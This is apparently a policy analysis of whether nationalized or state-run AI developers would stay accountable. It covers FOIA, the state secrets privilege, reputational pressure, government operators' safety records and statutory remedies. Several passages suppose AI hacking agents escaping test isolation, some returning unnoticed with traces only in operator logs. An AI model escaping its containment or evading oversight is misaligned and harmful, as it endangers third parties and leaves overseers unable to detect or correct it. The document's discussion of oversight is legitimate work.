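### The unpublished testing framework

The White House has refused in 2026 to release its rules for testing AI models. Around August 1 the administration finished the framework for the voluntary reviews in President Trump's June order. The companies at a White House meeting saw the framework and agreed to it, Nolan reported. The order classifies the tests of a model's hacking ability and the threshold at which a model qualifies for review but, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) pointed out, it doesn't classify the framework itself.

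The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA on August 7 and sued on September 1, naming the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other bodies (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). That office had proposed its first FOIA regulations only in March (Office of the National Cyber Director, *Implementing the Freedom of Information Act and Privacy Act*, 2026). The government first sent 132 pages, which Marcus said revealed the framework only "very partly" (*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right then urged the White House to publish the framework.

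Protect Democracy narrowed its request in September to four categories of records, including the framework's text and its legal basis. On October 30 the government replied that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of what it withheld:

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
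|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | 1 (classified), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| A draft executive order that discusses legal authority | 7 pages | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which "trusted partners" may use a model before release | 46 pages | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

The government argued that the messages needed protection because it had identified the partners from confidential customer lists it had received for national-security purposes. No court had ruled on any of these claims by early November.

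The request let outsiders learn, within 12 weeks, the framework's length and date, and that government lawyers had advised on its legal basis. A private company wouldn't have had to supply even an index. But a title and a page count don't show whether the reviews are any good. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it.

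The government would have stronger grounds for withholding a state-run developer's test logs than for withholding a seven-page rulebook that the companies have already seen. The Office of the National Cyber Director's *2025 Chief FOIA Officer Report* (2026) explains that agencies can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists. A reporter who asked whether an AI agent had escaped might then get no answer.

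### When the evidence is a state secret

People who sue can sometimes get evidence that FOIA exempts, but the state secrets privilege lets the government keep it out of court. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege. A judge then decides whether disclosure poses a reasonable danger of exposing military or other national-security secrets. If so, neither side can use the evidence, however badly the plaintiff needs it. The judge may have to dismiss the case if the parties can't argue it without risking disclosure of the secret.

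The leading case, *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), arose from the 1948 crash in Georgia of an Air Force bomber on a test flight with secret electronic equipment. The crash killed nine people. The widows of three civilians on board sued under the Federal Tort Claims Act and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, and the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without looking at the report. About half a century later, the families obtained a declassified copy, which described maintenance failures. They argued that it contained no secrets about the equipment and tried to reopen the case. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2005, accepting that the Air Force might have meant to protect technical details of the aircraft.

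A suit over an escaped military AI agent could easily go the same way. The government would hold the only full account of what happened, and a judge might never read it.

The state secrets privilege can also end a case against a private company. Five men sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had helped the CIA fly them to places where they were tortured. The government intervened and invoked the privilege, and in 2010 an appeals court dismissed the case by six votes to five. A private developer that runs classified tests could benefit in the same way without a change of ownership.

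### How customers reacted to OpenAI's defense contract

Reputation enforces a pledge only if people hear about the breach, enough of them leave to cost the developer money, and the developer changes its conduct. The best recent test began on February 28, 2026, when OpenAI announced a deal to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified work. Anthropic had just refused the department's terms.

US removals of the ChatGPT app immediately rose 295% in a day, according to figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). From then until March 3, removals were about three times the previous month's daily average. New US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose 51% on the Saturday, and it became the most popular free app in Apple's US store.

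These percentages make the boycott look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's, so Claude's numbers could rise sharply if even a small fraction of ChatGPT's users switched. ChatGPT's daily US users fell 13% on the Saturday, but Lee also found them only 2% below the previous week. Organizers of the QuitGPT campaign counted 1.5 million people who had taken action, including people who only shared a message. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* also reports that the research firm Similarweb cautioned that other factors may have helped Claude.

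The effect lasted for weeks, and part of it lasted into April. Claude's share of the website visits that Statcounter traces to chatbots was 0.92% in January, peaked at 3.6% about three weeks after the deal, and was still 2.66% in April, according to TechRadar's *New figures claim ChatGPT usage at 'all-time low'* (2026). Futurism reported that removals of ChatGPT were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April.

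ChatGPT still kept growing, reaching a billion monthly app users by June (TechSpot, *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). Its market share fell below 50% for the first time that month, but many users were choosing Google's Gemini (Hale, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, 2026). Google had no part in the February dispute, so ordinary competition probably explains much of the decline.

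OpenAI quickly changed its conduct. On March 2 it announced new contract language stating that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services (OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026)). Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", as quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

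OpenAI kept the contract, though, and acted before it could have known how much revenue it would lose. Criticism from the press or its own staff may have mattered as much as the cancellations. OpenAI had also announced the deal itself, so users had nothing to uncover, which makes this an easier case than a secret breach of a testing pledge.

### What other industries suggest

Research on corporate misconduct finds that markets punish some kinds of dishonesty far more than regulators do. In *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found that American companies that falsified their accounts lost an average of 38% of their market value when the news came out. They attributed about a quarter of that loss to investors learning the companies' true finances, 9% to expected legal penalties, and the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that the companies would do business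 on worse terms because people no longer trusted them.

A firm's reputational loss depends heavily on whom it harmed. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied British financial firms that regulators had penalized. Firms that had harmed customers or investors suffered reputational losses nearly nine times their fines, but firms that had harmed other parties suffered no such loss. In a 2011 version of the paper, Armour and colleagues found that share prices rose slightly after fines for harming other parties.

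Evidence from the United States supports the same conclusion. Alexander (1999) found that reports of customers leaving and managers losing their jobs were more common after crimes against customers than after crimes such as pollution, which harm third parties. The asset manager Mirova summarizes a study of environmental violations that found the companies' reputational losses were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

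This is a problem for a pledge to isolate dangerous tests, because the pledge mostly protects people who aren't the developer's customers. What happened to Hugging Face didn't make ChatGPT any less useful for everyday tasks like writing emails. Business customers may be more concerned, since an agent that breaks into one company's servers could break into theirs. But if AI companies resemble the ones in these studies, the market will punish a developer much more reliably for lying to its customers than for endangering other people.

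Researchers know less about whether a damaged reputation improves conduct. *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, which examines companies after data breaches, notes that little previous work had asked what firms do to repair the damage. A company can respond by fixing its security or by spending the money on looking responsible.

### When protecting a reputation means staying silent

Because a company's reputation depends on what people find out, the company can also benefit from hiding things. On September 2, 2026, people who had been present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman. Eight months before the attack, OpenAI's systems had flagged the alleged shooter's ChatGPT account for planning gun violence. The company closed the account but didn't tell the police, and the user opened another.

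In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI's investigators recommended alerting the Canadian police and that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim that public relations played any part "completely untrue". No court has tested the allegation, and a company can have good reasons to hesitate before reporting users' private conversations to the police. Altman has apologized for not alerting the police.

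Whatever happened at OpenAI, reputation does give developers an incentive to be honest, but only when someone else is likely to reveal the truth. Suppose a developer would lose $100 million in business by disclosing a dangerous failure, and $300 million if someone else exposed it after a cover-up. If the chance of exposure is 50%, hiding the failure costs $150 million on average, so disclosure is cheaper. If the chance is 10%, hiding it costs only $30 million on average, so hiding it is cheaper.

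A takeover that closed off leaks, evaluations and court discovery would lower that chance. The officials in charge would be protecting careers and budgets instead of sales, but they would face the same temptation and could legally classify the evidence.

### What a developer with a guaranteed budget still has to fear

A state-run developer that sells to the public can still lose customers if they have alternatives. Users could switch to a competitor if the government took over one company, but they would have to settle for foreign or weaker models if it took over all the leading American developers. Lost sales would also put less pressure on a state-run developer than on a private company if Congress made up the difference. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described state-owned firms that expect the government to cover their losses as having a "soft budget constraint".

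A developer with no public customers depends on politicians for money, and politicians react to bad press. In 2002, newspapers reported on Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that aimed to find terrorists by searching Americans' personal data. Congress cut off most of its funding the following year, though no court had ruled against it. But parts of the work reportedly continued at the NSA under a classified budget, where the public couldn't follow them.

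Recruits are harder to replace than money. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, which involved analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon. Some resigned, and Google let its contract expire. A government laboratory would be at least as vulnerable to departures, since federal salaries are usually far below what leading AI researchers can earn elsewhere. Its staff would have less power if the government had taken over every company they might move to, or if they had been willing to do the secret work from the start.

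The table separates developers that sell to the public from those that don't, and assumes that private rivals still exist.

| Legal form | Press scrutiny | Reputation, if it sells to the public | Reputation, if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private company under direction | Holds for commercial work, weakens for classified work | Holds | Weakens: investors and recruits can still leave |
| Private company with a minority state shareholding | Holds | Holds | Weakens in the same way |
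| Conservatorship | Weakens: the conservator controls disclosure, and FOIA barely helps | Weakens, because the state can cover losses | Lapses, except among recruits |
| Government corporation | Weakens, though FOIA usually applies | Weakens, because the state can cover losses | Lapses, except among recruits |
| Unclassified agency unit | Weakens, though FOIA applies | Weakens further, because its budget doesn't depend on sales | Lapses, except among recruits |
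| Intelligence unit | Lapses, apart from leaks and victims' reports | Unlikely to arise | Lapses, except among cleared staff |

One organization can also fall into two of these categories. A government corporation might sell a chatbot to millions of people while testing hacking agents in a classified laboratory. Its customers could punish it for a bad chatbot, but they could not know whether the laboratory kept its agents offline.

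## Checking the assessment against the record of state-run operators

The assessment so far rests mostly on statutes and court decisions. If it is right, government-owned operators should break safety rules more often than private ones and face milder consequences when they do. Governments have run power plants, waterworks and weapons factories for decades, so we can check this against their record.

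### Public and private facilities under the same rules

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) makes the most direct comparison of public and private facilities, using two American environmental laws that bind both. For the Clean Air Act, it covers 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, it covers 4,277 water utilities, 89% of them public, from 2010 to 2013. Konisky and Teodoro chose these industries because public and private operators in them do much the same work.

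The researchers took violations from Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) records. They used regression to separate the effect of ownership from the effects of a facility's size, its past violations, the income and makeup of the surrounding county, and differences between states and years. Then they compared how often regulators punished the facilities that had broken the rules.

| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
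|---|---|---|
| Plant or hospital breaks air-quality rules | About 9% more likely | Yes |
| Plant or hospital becomes a "high-priority violator" | About 20% more likely | Yes |
| Water utility's health violations | 14% more | Yes |
| Water utility's failures to test or report properly | 29% more | Yes |
| Violating plant or hospital receives any sanction | About 1% less likely | No |
| Violating plant or hospital receives a financial penalty | About 20% less likely | Yes |
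| Violating water utility faces formal enforcement | About 3% less likely | No |

The air-quality gaps are smaller than they look, at about one percentage point each. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other large source of air pollution, the gap in violations was no longer statistically significant, probably because the facilities differed too much from one another. Of the results on punishment, only the one for financial penalties is solid. The researchers still give the water result some weight because they had data on nearly every large utility, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

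The 29% figure is the most relevant to AI. A utility can exceed a contamination limit because its river is dirty, but its management is responsible if nobody takes the samples or publishes the results. A developer fails in the same way if it skips its tests or withholds the results.

Konisky and Teodoro's explanation is political. A company complies when that costs less than the likely punishment, and it can usually pass the cost on to customers. The manager of a public agency has to persuade politicians to fund compliance. An agency also risks less by breaking the rules. It rarely loses business to a competitor, and regulators are reluctant to fine it because the public they are supposed to protect would pay. Threatening to close an agency is also ineffective when the regulator can hardly carry out the threat, as with the EPA and the Navy.

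Agencies can also bypass a regulator by getting an exemption from Congress. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped the Tennessee Valley Authority from completing the Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish. Congress exempted the dam the next year, and the authority finished it.

The study measures outcomes, so it can't show that politics caused them. Public operators may have harder jobs, since they often serve places that no company wants to serve. Konisky himself cautioned against simplistic conclusions in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

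Other studies of water systems mostly had similar results. Allaire, Wu and Lall examined about 17,900 American systems over more than three decades and reported in 2018 that private ownership was associated with better compliance. Wallsten and Kosec had concluded in 2008 that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro argue that the 2008 figures do show several differences. The pattern was reversed in federal prisons, where the Justice Department's inspector general found in 2016 that privately run prisons had more safety and security incidents per inmate, in most categories, than comparable government-run ones. The two groups held different kinds of inmates, which may explain part of the gap.

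This evidence supports the "weakens" verdicts, because regulators seem to press public bodies less hard even when they have the power to do so. It doesn't show that governments are worse at safety in general. It is also much weaker evidence for the "lapses" verdicts, because local governments, which have no federal immunity, owned 87% of the public power plants in the study, and only 15 plants were federal.

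### The nuclear weapons complex

The American nuclear weapons complex is a better guide to what happens when the enforcement pressures lapse. The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the sites, and contractors run most of them. Congress has let DOE and its predecessors regulate their own nuclear and worker safety since 1946, according to *Department of Energy* (2002), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

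DOE also resisted laws that Congress had written for everyone. At Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for bombs, DOE argued that national security exempted it from environmental law, according to A People's Atlas of Nuclear Colorado. Managers kept contaminated buildings in use to meet production targets and treated waste disposal as a lesser concern. In 1984, a federal judge rejected DOE's claim that it was exempt from the main hazardous-waste law, in a suit an environmental group had brought over a weapons plant in Tennessee.

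James Stone, an engineer who had lost his job at Rocky Flats, took allegations of environmental crimes to the FBI in 1987. On June 6, 1989, nearly 100 agents raided the plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Weapons Plant Target of Federal Raid* (1989) described this as the Justice Department's first criminal investigation of such a facility. The agents took 135 boxes of records, and another 49 came from DOE's offices in Albuquerque, according to Exchange Monitor's *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*.

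The raid is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the earlier sections, because one part of the executive branch investigated another's site. But only the contractor, Rockwell International, was punished. It pleaded guilty in March 1992 to ten environmental crimes and agreed to an $18.5 million fine. Calhoun writes in *Wake-up Call* that the grand jury had wanted to indict eight individuals and that the government charged none of them. In their own report, Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), the jurors accused DOE of conspiring with Rockwell to break the law.

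The fine was also too small. A congressional panel calculated that it was $4 million less than Rockwell had earned from running the plant during the years of illegal pollution, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant*. DOE had set up the contract in a way that allowed this. Its own history of the site, Buffer's *Beyond the Buildings at the place called "Rocky Flats"* (2003), explains that contractors' profits depended on subjective performance ratings and that they were protected from most financial risks.

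Taxpayers are still paying for the cleanup. DOE's environmental liability was $538.6 billion in fiscal year 2025, about four fifths of the federal government's total, according to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that more than $417 billion of the previous year's $544 billion was for the office that cleans up after weapons production and government nuclear research. Outside auditors couldn't get enough evidence to support parts of the liability estimates for four sites or programs, including Hanford in Washington State, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2025 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025).

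The bill shows how large a cost an operator can run up when no outsider can make it pay as the costs arise. It doesn't measure lawbreaking, because making plutonium produces dangerous waste however carefully people do it, and much of this waste is older than the laws on how to handle it.

### DOE's promises about oversight

DOE has also made something like a safety pledge. In 1993 its leaders committed to outside regulation of worker safety, and the department announced that it would phase out self-regulation over ten years, according to GAO's *Department of Energy* (1998). The phase-out was supposed to start with legislation by 1998. GAO's *Department of Energy* (1999) reports that DOE instead ran a pilot program with two outside regulators, then disagreed with one of them about whether regulation was worth the cost. By 2002 officials called the department's position "neutral" and wanted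 another study. DOE was still regulating itself, and nobody could have sued it for changing its position.

Congress did create a watchdog, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, in 1988. The board can inspect the weapons sites and make recommendations, but it can't fine anyone or shut anything down. It is the only federal agency that independently oversees safety at about 100 defense nuclear facilities, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025). The president appoints its five members, and the Senate must confirm them. By 2026 only one member, Patricia Lee, was left, and the board can't issue recommendations or hold hearings with a single member.

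In January 2026 the board told Congress that DOE was overdue on safety rules it had promised in its own plan, including an order due in December 2024 (Lee, *Report to Congress*, 2026). The board had also spent five months trying to review fire protection at an underground laboratory. While it waited, DOE's nuclear security officials conditionally exempted the laboratory from fire and life-safety requirements, although their own experts had found no technical justification for an exemption.

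Access then got worse. DOE explicitly refused eight of the board's requests in the first half of 2026, some of them for information it had long provided, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to DNFSB, board says* (2026). One blocked review concerned the equipment that protects nuclear explosives from stray electricity at the Pantex plant in Texas. The board also stopped posting its routine site reports while it worked with DOE on a review of sensitive information (Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*). In late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) listed schedules of highly hazardous activities among the information DOE was withholding.

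A department that writes its own safety rules can change them without telling the public. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) revealed that in late 2025 DOE overhauled its safety orders for a program of experimental commercial reactors and showed them to the companies involved but not to the public. DOE said it was committed to the highest safety standards. When the orders were released, NPR counted 750 fewer pages than before, a cut of about two thirds. An AI unit could cut its testing rules in the same way, which would remove the specific, binding procedures that an injured firm's negligence claim depends on.

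Compensation claims meet similar resistance. A 2018 Washington State law presumed that certain illnesses among Hanford workers came from the job. The Supreme Court later struck it down, but the state had already replaced it with a broader law. *Nuclear Weapons Waste Made Workers Sick* (Giordano and Block, 2026) reports that DOE has spent nearly $12 million fighting sick workers' claims since 2018 and has not recommended approving any of the 102 new claims filed since 2023. Private employers also contest claims, but few can use public money to do so for this long.

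### General Motors under the Treasury

General Motors is the best-known recent case of a large American manufacturer whose main shareholder was the government. The Treasury held about 61% of the company when GM came out of bankruptcy in July 2009, cut its stake to about a third in November 2010 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, GM began recalling 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

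GM had received reports of the problem years before the government invested. Prosecutors later established that by the spring of 2012 it knew the switch could disable airbags. The law required GM to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, within five working days, but it didn't do so until February 2014. The government's shareholding therefore doesn't seem to have caused GM's dishonesty, though it didn't prevent it.

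Government ownership does not appear to explain why NHTSA declined to open an investigation into the airbag failures in 2010, when the Treasury was the majority owner. The agency had also declined in 2007, before the government owned any shares, and the Transportation Department's inspector general blamed poor data analysis and inadequate training. It is still natural to suspect that ownership makes regulators lenient. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share Kalash's worry about state shareholdings and blame Norway's oil investments for its timidity on climate policy.

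House Republicans raised the same suspicion over the Chevrolet Volt, GM's plug-in car. One caught fire in June 2011, three weeks after a government crash test, and the public didn't hear about it until November. The head of NHTSA denied protecting GM. There is no direct evidence that the Treasury's stake made the regulator more lenient in either case, although a regulator's reluctance is hard to prove from outside.

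The switch case does support one of the earlier verdicts. Brooke Melton, a nurse in Georgia, died in one of the cars in March 2010, and her parents sued. An engineer working for their lawyer discovered that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number, and in April 2013 the lawyer deposed the GM engineer responsible. The Treasury still owned shares at the time, but GM was an ordinary company, so the family could use ordinary discovery against it. In 2015 GM paid $900 million to settle the criminal case, in which prosecutors also accused it of misleading consumers about the cars' safety.

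GM lost some of its bankruptcy protection because it had concealed the defect. The new company had bought the old one's assets free of most earlier claims, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that it couldn't use that protection against car owners who hadn't been told about the defect.

### The argument that public ownership makes developers safer

Schneier and Sanders (2026) defend public ownership on safety grounds in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They point out that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI more responsibly than big corporations would, and argue that the market then turned the companies into big corporations. They propose making both companies public agencies if investors abandon them. Research would move to something like the national laboratories, under congressional oversight, and the data centers would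 become utilities. With no investors to impress, the agencies could limit their training runs and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence.

There is good evidence that an owner's pursuit of profit can hurt people. A study of American nursing homes by Atul Gupta and colleagues found that deaths among short-stay patients rose by about a tenth after private equity firms bought the homes. But the profit motive doesn't always make things less safe. Catherine Hausman found in 2014 that American nuclear power plants became no less safe after their owners sold them to companies that had to compete in open markets. An unsafe reactor has to shut down and stops earning money, while an AI developer whose agents escape during a test can usually keep selling subscriptions, so the nursing homes may be the closer parallel.

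Some state operators have excellent safety records. The Navy's nuclear propulsion program has run reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to the Navy. This record is evidence against a simple claim that self-regulation fails, because no outside regulator licenses the program's reactors and the safety board that oversees the weapons sites has no authority over them. A single director, who normally serves for eight years, is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal. The Navy also has a strong reason to be careful, since one accident could close foreign ports to its ships. Outsiders can test harbor water for leaks, but they can't count near misses.

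The Navy's submarine safety program is another example. From 1915 to 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of these, the *Thresher*, sank with 129 people aboard, the Navy began to certify every part that keeps the sea out or allows the boat to surface. It has lost one submarine since then, which had not been certified.

NASA had no shareholders either, but it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 after its contractor's engineers had warned against launching in the cold. All seven people aboard died. A presidential commission found that pressure to keep to an ambitious launch schedule had contributed to the accident. A government-owned AI developer would lose the commercial motive to rush, but it would still face whatever deadlines the government set. Schneier and Sanders's proposal would probably make AI safer if Congress also adopted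 its call to give up the race.

Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built with public computing power, is the closest thing to a working example. Sanders and Schneier say it is far more transparent than OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models and complies better with EU rules, though it can't match their performance. Its builders are under much less pressure to hide anything, because it isn't near the frontier and no army depends on it.

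### How far the comparison carries

A federal AI laboratory would have much in common with DOE's weapons complex. Its work would be dangerous, partly secret and hard for outsiders to understand. Contractors would do some of it, and officials would cite a foreign rival to justify haste. DOE's treatment of its safety board is therefore a fair warning of how an AI watchdog could be treated if it had no power to compel access.

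But pollution leaves evidence, so Colorado could sample the soil around Rocky Flats decades later, whereas an AI agent that escapes and returns without damaging anything may leave a trace only in the operator's own logs. Water regulators also have numerical limits for each contaminant, and nobody has agreed on comparable limits for AI. Both differences make violations harder to detect at an AI laboratory than at a waterworks, so it would be a mistake to use Konisky and Teodoro's percentages as forecasts. The Navy's success may not transfer either, because its engineers refine a few reactor designs over decades, while AI developers replace their models within months.

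Nearly all of this record concerns legal duties. The plants and utilities broke statutes, Rockwell pleaded guilty to crimes, and GM missed a legal deadline for reporting a defect. The accusation that GM misled car buyers is closer to a broken pledge, but GM was still a company subject to ordinary fraud law.

The only evidence on promises by a government operator is DOE's plan to give up self-regulation and its overdue safety rules. Two examples from one department are too few to show how often state operators keep their promises. DOE dropped the first promise without penalty. On the second, the board could only write to Congress, and Lee reported that by April DOE had supplied one of the five items on the board's January list.

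## Replacing the lost levers by statute

DOE could drop its promise of outside regulation because no statute gave anyone the right to hold the department to it. A legislature can create such a right in the law that brings an AI developer into government. How much it needs to add depends on the checks that government agencies already face, including several that private companies don't.

### Checks that apply only to public bodies

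Congress has the most power. It can question officials in public, subpoena documents and cut a program's budget. It can also turn a pledge into law by adding a condition to a spending bill, such as a ban on using the money to test hacking agents on internet-connected machines. A hearing alone can only expose a breach, and Congress has trouble enforcing subpoenas against officials. In 2012 the House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt for withholding documents about a gun-trafficking investigation. The Justice Department, which Holder led, declined to prosecute, and the House's own lawsuit lasted more than six years. A majority from the president's party may not request documents in the first place.

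GAO, Congress's auditor, is harder for a president to control. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves a single 15-year term. But GAO can only investigate and recommend. It can sue an agency for records, except those about activities the president designates as foreign intelligence. In 2002 a judge dismissed its suit over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO didn't appeal.

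Inspectors general work inside the agencies, so they can often see more than GAO. They can publish findings but can't order changes, and the secretary of war can block an inquiry into intelligence matters or operational plans if Congress is notified. President Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). The average office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and the offices are issuing fewer reports (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*). *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) also describes canceled reports and deleted web pages. Former leaders of the inspectors general's council have recommended reforms to protect its independence (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*).

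Courts can enforce an agency's pledge under the Administrative Procedure Act, but only if the agency has written it into a regulation. Courts make agencies follow their regulations and give good reasons for repealing them, so a regulation would be harder for an AI agency to drop than a pledge on its website. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled against the Reagan administration for dropping, without adequate reasons, a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars.

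The Act doesn't provide damages, and plaintiffs must show an injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists couldn't challenge a surveillance law because they couldn't show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. People who suspected secret AI tests would have the same difficulty. Congress can also exempt a government body from court review under the Act, as it largely did for the Postal Service.

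Constitutional claims protect people from the government, so they could support a pledge not to use AI for unlawful surveillance. They wouldn't help much with careless testing, such as an engineer forgetting to disconnect a cable, because the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that mere carelessness doesn't violate the right to due process. In that case, a prisoner slipped on a pillow that a deputy had left on the jail stairs.

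| Check | What it can do about the isolation pledge | Dependence on the government that owns the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Congress | Expose a breach, or enforce the pledge by making it law | High if the president's party controls both chambers, otherwise moderate |
| GAO | Expose a breach | Low, except that agencies control access to secret work |
| Inspector general | Expose a breach | High, because the president can dismiss the inspector |
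| Administrative Procedure Act | Enforce the pledge if it is a binding regulation | Low for the judges, but the agency writes the regulation |
| Constitutional claims | Little, unless the breach also violates someone's rights | Low for the judges, but the government holds the evidence |

None of these checks lets an injured third party or a state official enforce an ordinary published pledge. Congress would have to create that right, and courts interpret such statutes narrowly.

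### Why courts demand explicit wording

In 1986 Ohio sued DOE over its uranium plant at Fernald, which had released more than 300,000 pounds of uranium particles into the air over 35 years, according to Percival's *Overcoming Interpretive Formalism*. By the time *Department of Energy v. Ohio* reached the Supreme Court, the two sides had settled almost everything, including the size of the fine if DOE owed one. They still disagreed about whether Congress had allowed states to fine federal agencies for past violations.

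DOE accepted that it needed permits and that a court could impose "coercive" fines to make it obey an order, but it denied that it owed "punitive" fines for past violations. Ohio pointed out that Congress had included the United States among the "persons" whom citizens could sue under the water and waste laws. But the penalty sections used the general definition of "person", which left the United States out. The Court held, with three justices dissenting on this point, that Congress had let people sue the government without allowing courts to impose punitive fines on it.

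The water law also said the government was liable for "civil penalties arising under Federal law", but the majority couldn't find a satisfactory meaning for the phrase. "Perhaps someone was careless," Justice David Souter wrote in the opinion, available on FindLaw. DOE won because the government's consent was unclear.

The rule protects public money. Souter worried that punitive fines could drain the Treasury even when the responsible official was willing and able to comply in the future. Explicit wording at least shows that Congress knowingly accepted that cost. Percival argues that the rule comes from private lawsuits and works badly for regulation, because it gives agencies a second chance to resist duties that Congress meant to impose. The history supports this criticism, since Congress had to amend the air-pollution law after *Hancock* and was still arguing about fines under the waste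 law in 1992.

Even a clear waiver may not be enough. In *Flamingo*, Congress had waived the Postal Service's immunity from suit, but the claim failed because the Postal Service wasn't a "person" under antitrust law, according to the summary on vLex. A takeover statute therefore has to let people sue the developer and make the relevant law apply to it.

### How Congress let states fine federal sites

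In 1989 the House voted 380 to 39 to let states fine federal sites for breaking hazardous-waste law, but the Senate did not pass the bill. The Ohio ruling revived the effort, and less than six months later, on October 6, 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed the Federal Facility Compliance Act.

The Act's text, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, counters the Court's ruling in nearly the same words. Federal bodies must pay fines "regardless of whether such penalties or fines are punitive or coercive in nature". The Act "expressly waives" immunity, covers permits and reporting, and lets the Environmental Protection Agency issue orders to other agencies. Officials don't personally owe civil fines for acts within their duties, but they can face criminal charges under federal or state waste law. States must generally spend the fines on environmental protection, a condition Congress added because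 of fears that they would use federal sites to raise revenue.

New Mexico later used the kind of power that Ohio had lacked. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste packed with the wrong absorbent burst in DOE's underground repository near Carlsbad. The state proposed about $54 million in fines against DOE and its contractors over the repository and the laboratory that had packed the drum. DOE settled by agreeing to spend more than $73 million, largely on roads and water projects in the state. Regulators had usually gotten far less from DOE. Percival notes that in 1991 DOE paid a $100,000 fine when its budget was about $20 billion.

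The Act's limits would matter just as much for AI. It changed only the waste law, so states still can't collect punitive fines from federal sites under the Clean Water Act. Federal appeals courts have disagreed about the Clean Air Act. One let Tennessee fine a federal site in 1999, but another refused to let the city of Jacksonville fine the Navy in 2003. The 1992 waiver also wasn't retroactive, according to the conference report published by the EPA. An AI statute without a retroactivity clause might not cover escapes before it passed.

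The president can exempt a federal site for up to a year at a time if that is in the "paramount interest" of the country. Lack of money doesn't justify an exemption unless the president asked Congress for the money and Congress refused. Congress originally required an annual report on these exemptions, but that requirement ended in 2000.

### The Postal Service clause

The closest precedent for a deception claim is a 2006 amendment to postal law. Section 409(d) of Title 39 of the U.S. Code treats the Postal Service as a "person" under the FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and removes any immunity it would otherwise have from suit in federal court for violating that ban. This solves both problems from *Flamingo*. The deception rule covers all of the Postal Service's activities, while the matching antitrust rule excludes mail on which it has a legal monopoly.

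Two other provisions strengthen the clause. The Justice Department may not defend the Postal Service in these cases, so the Postal Service has to use its own lawyers. It must also pay judgments, including those for deceptive statements, from its own funds rather than the Treasury's central fund.

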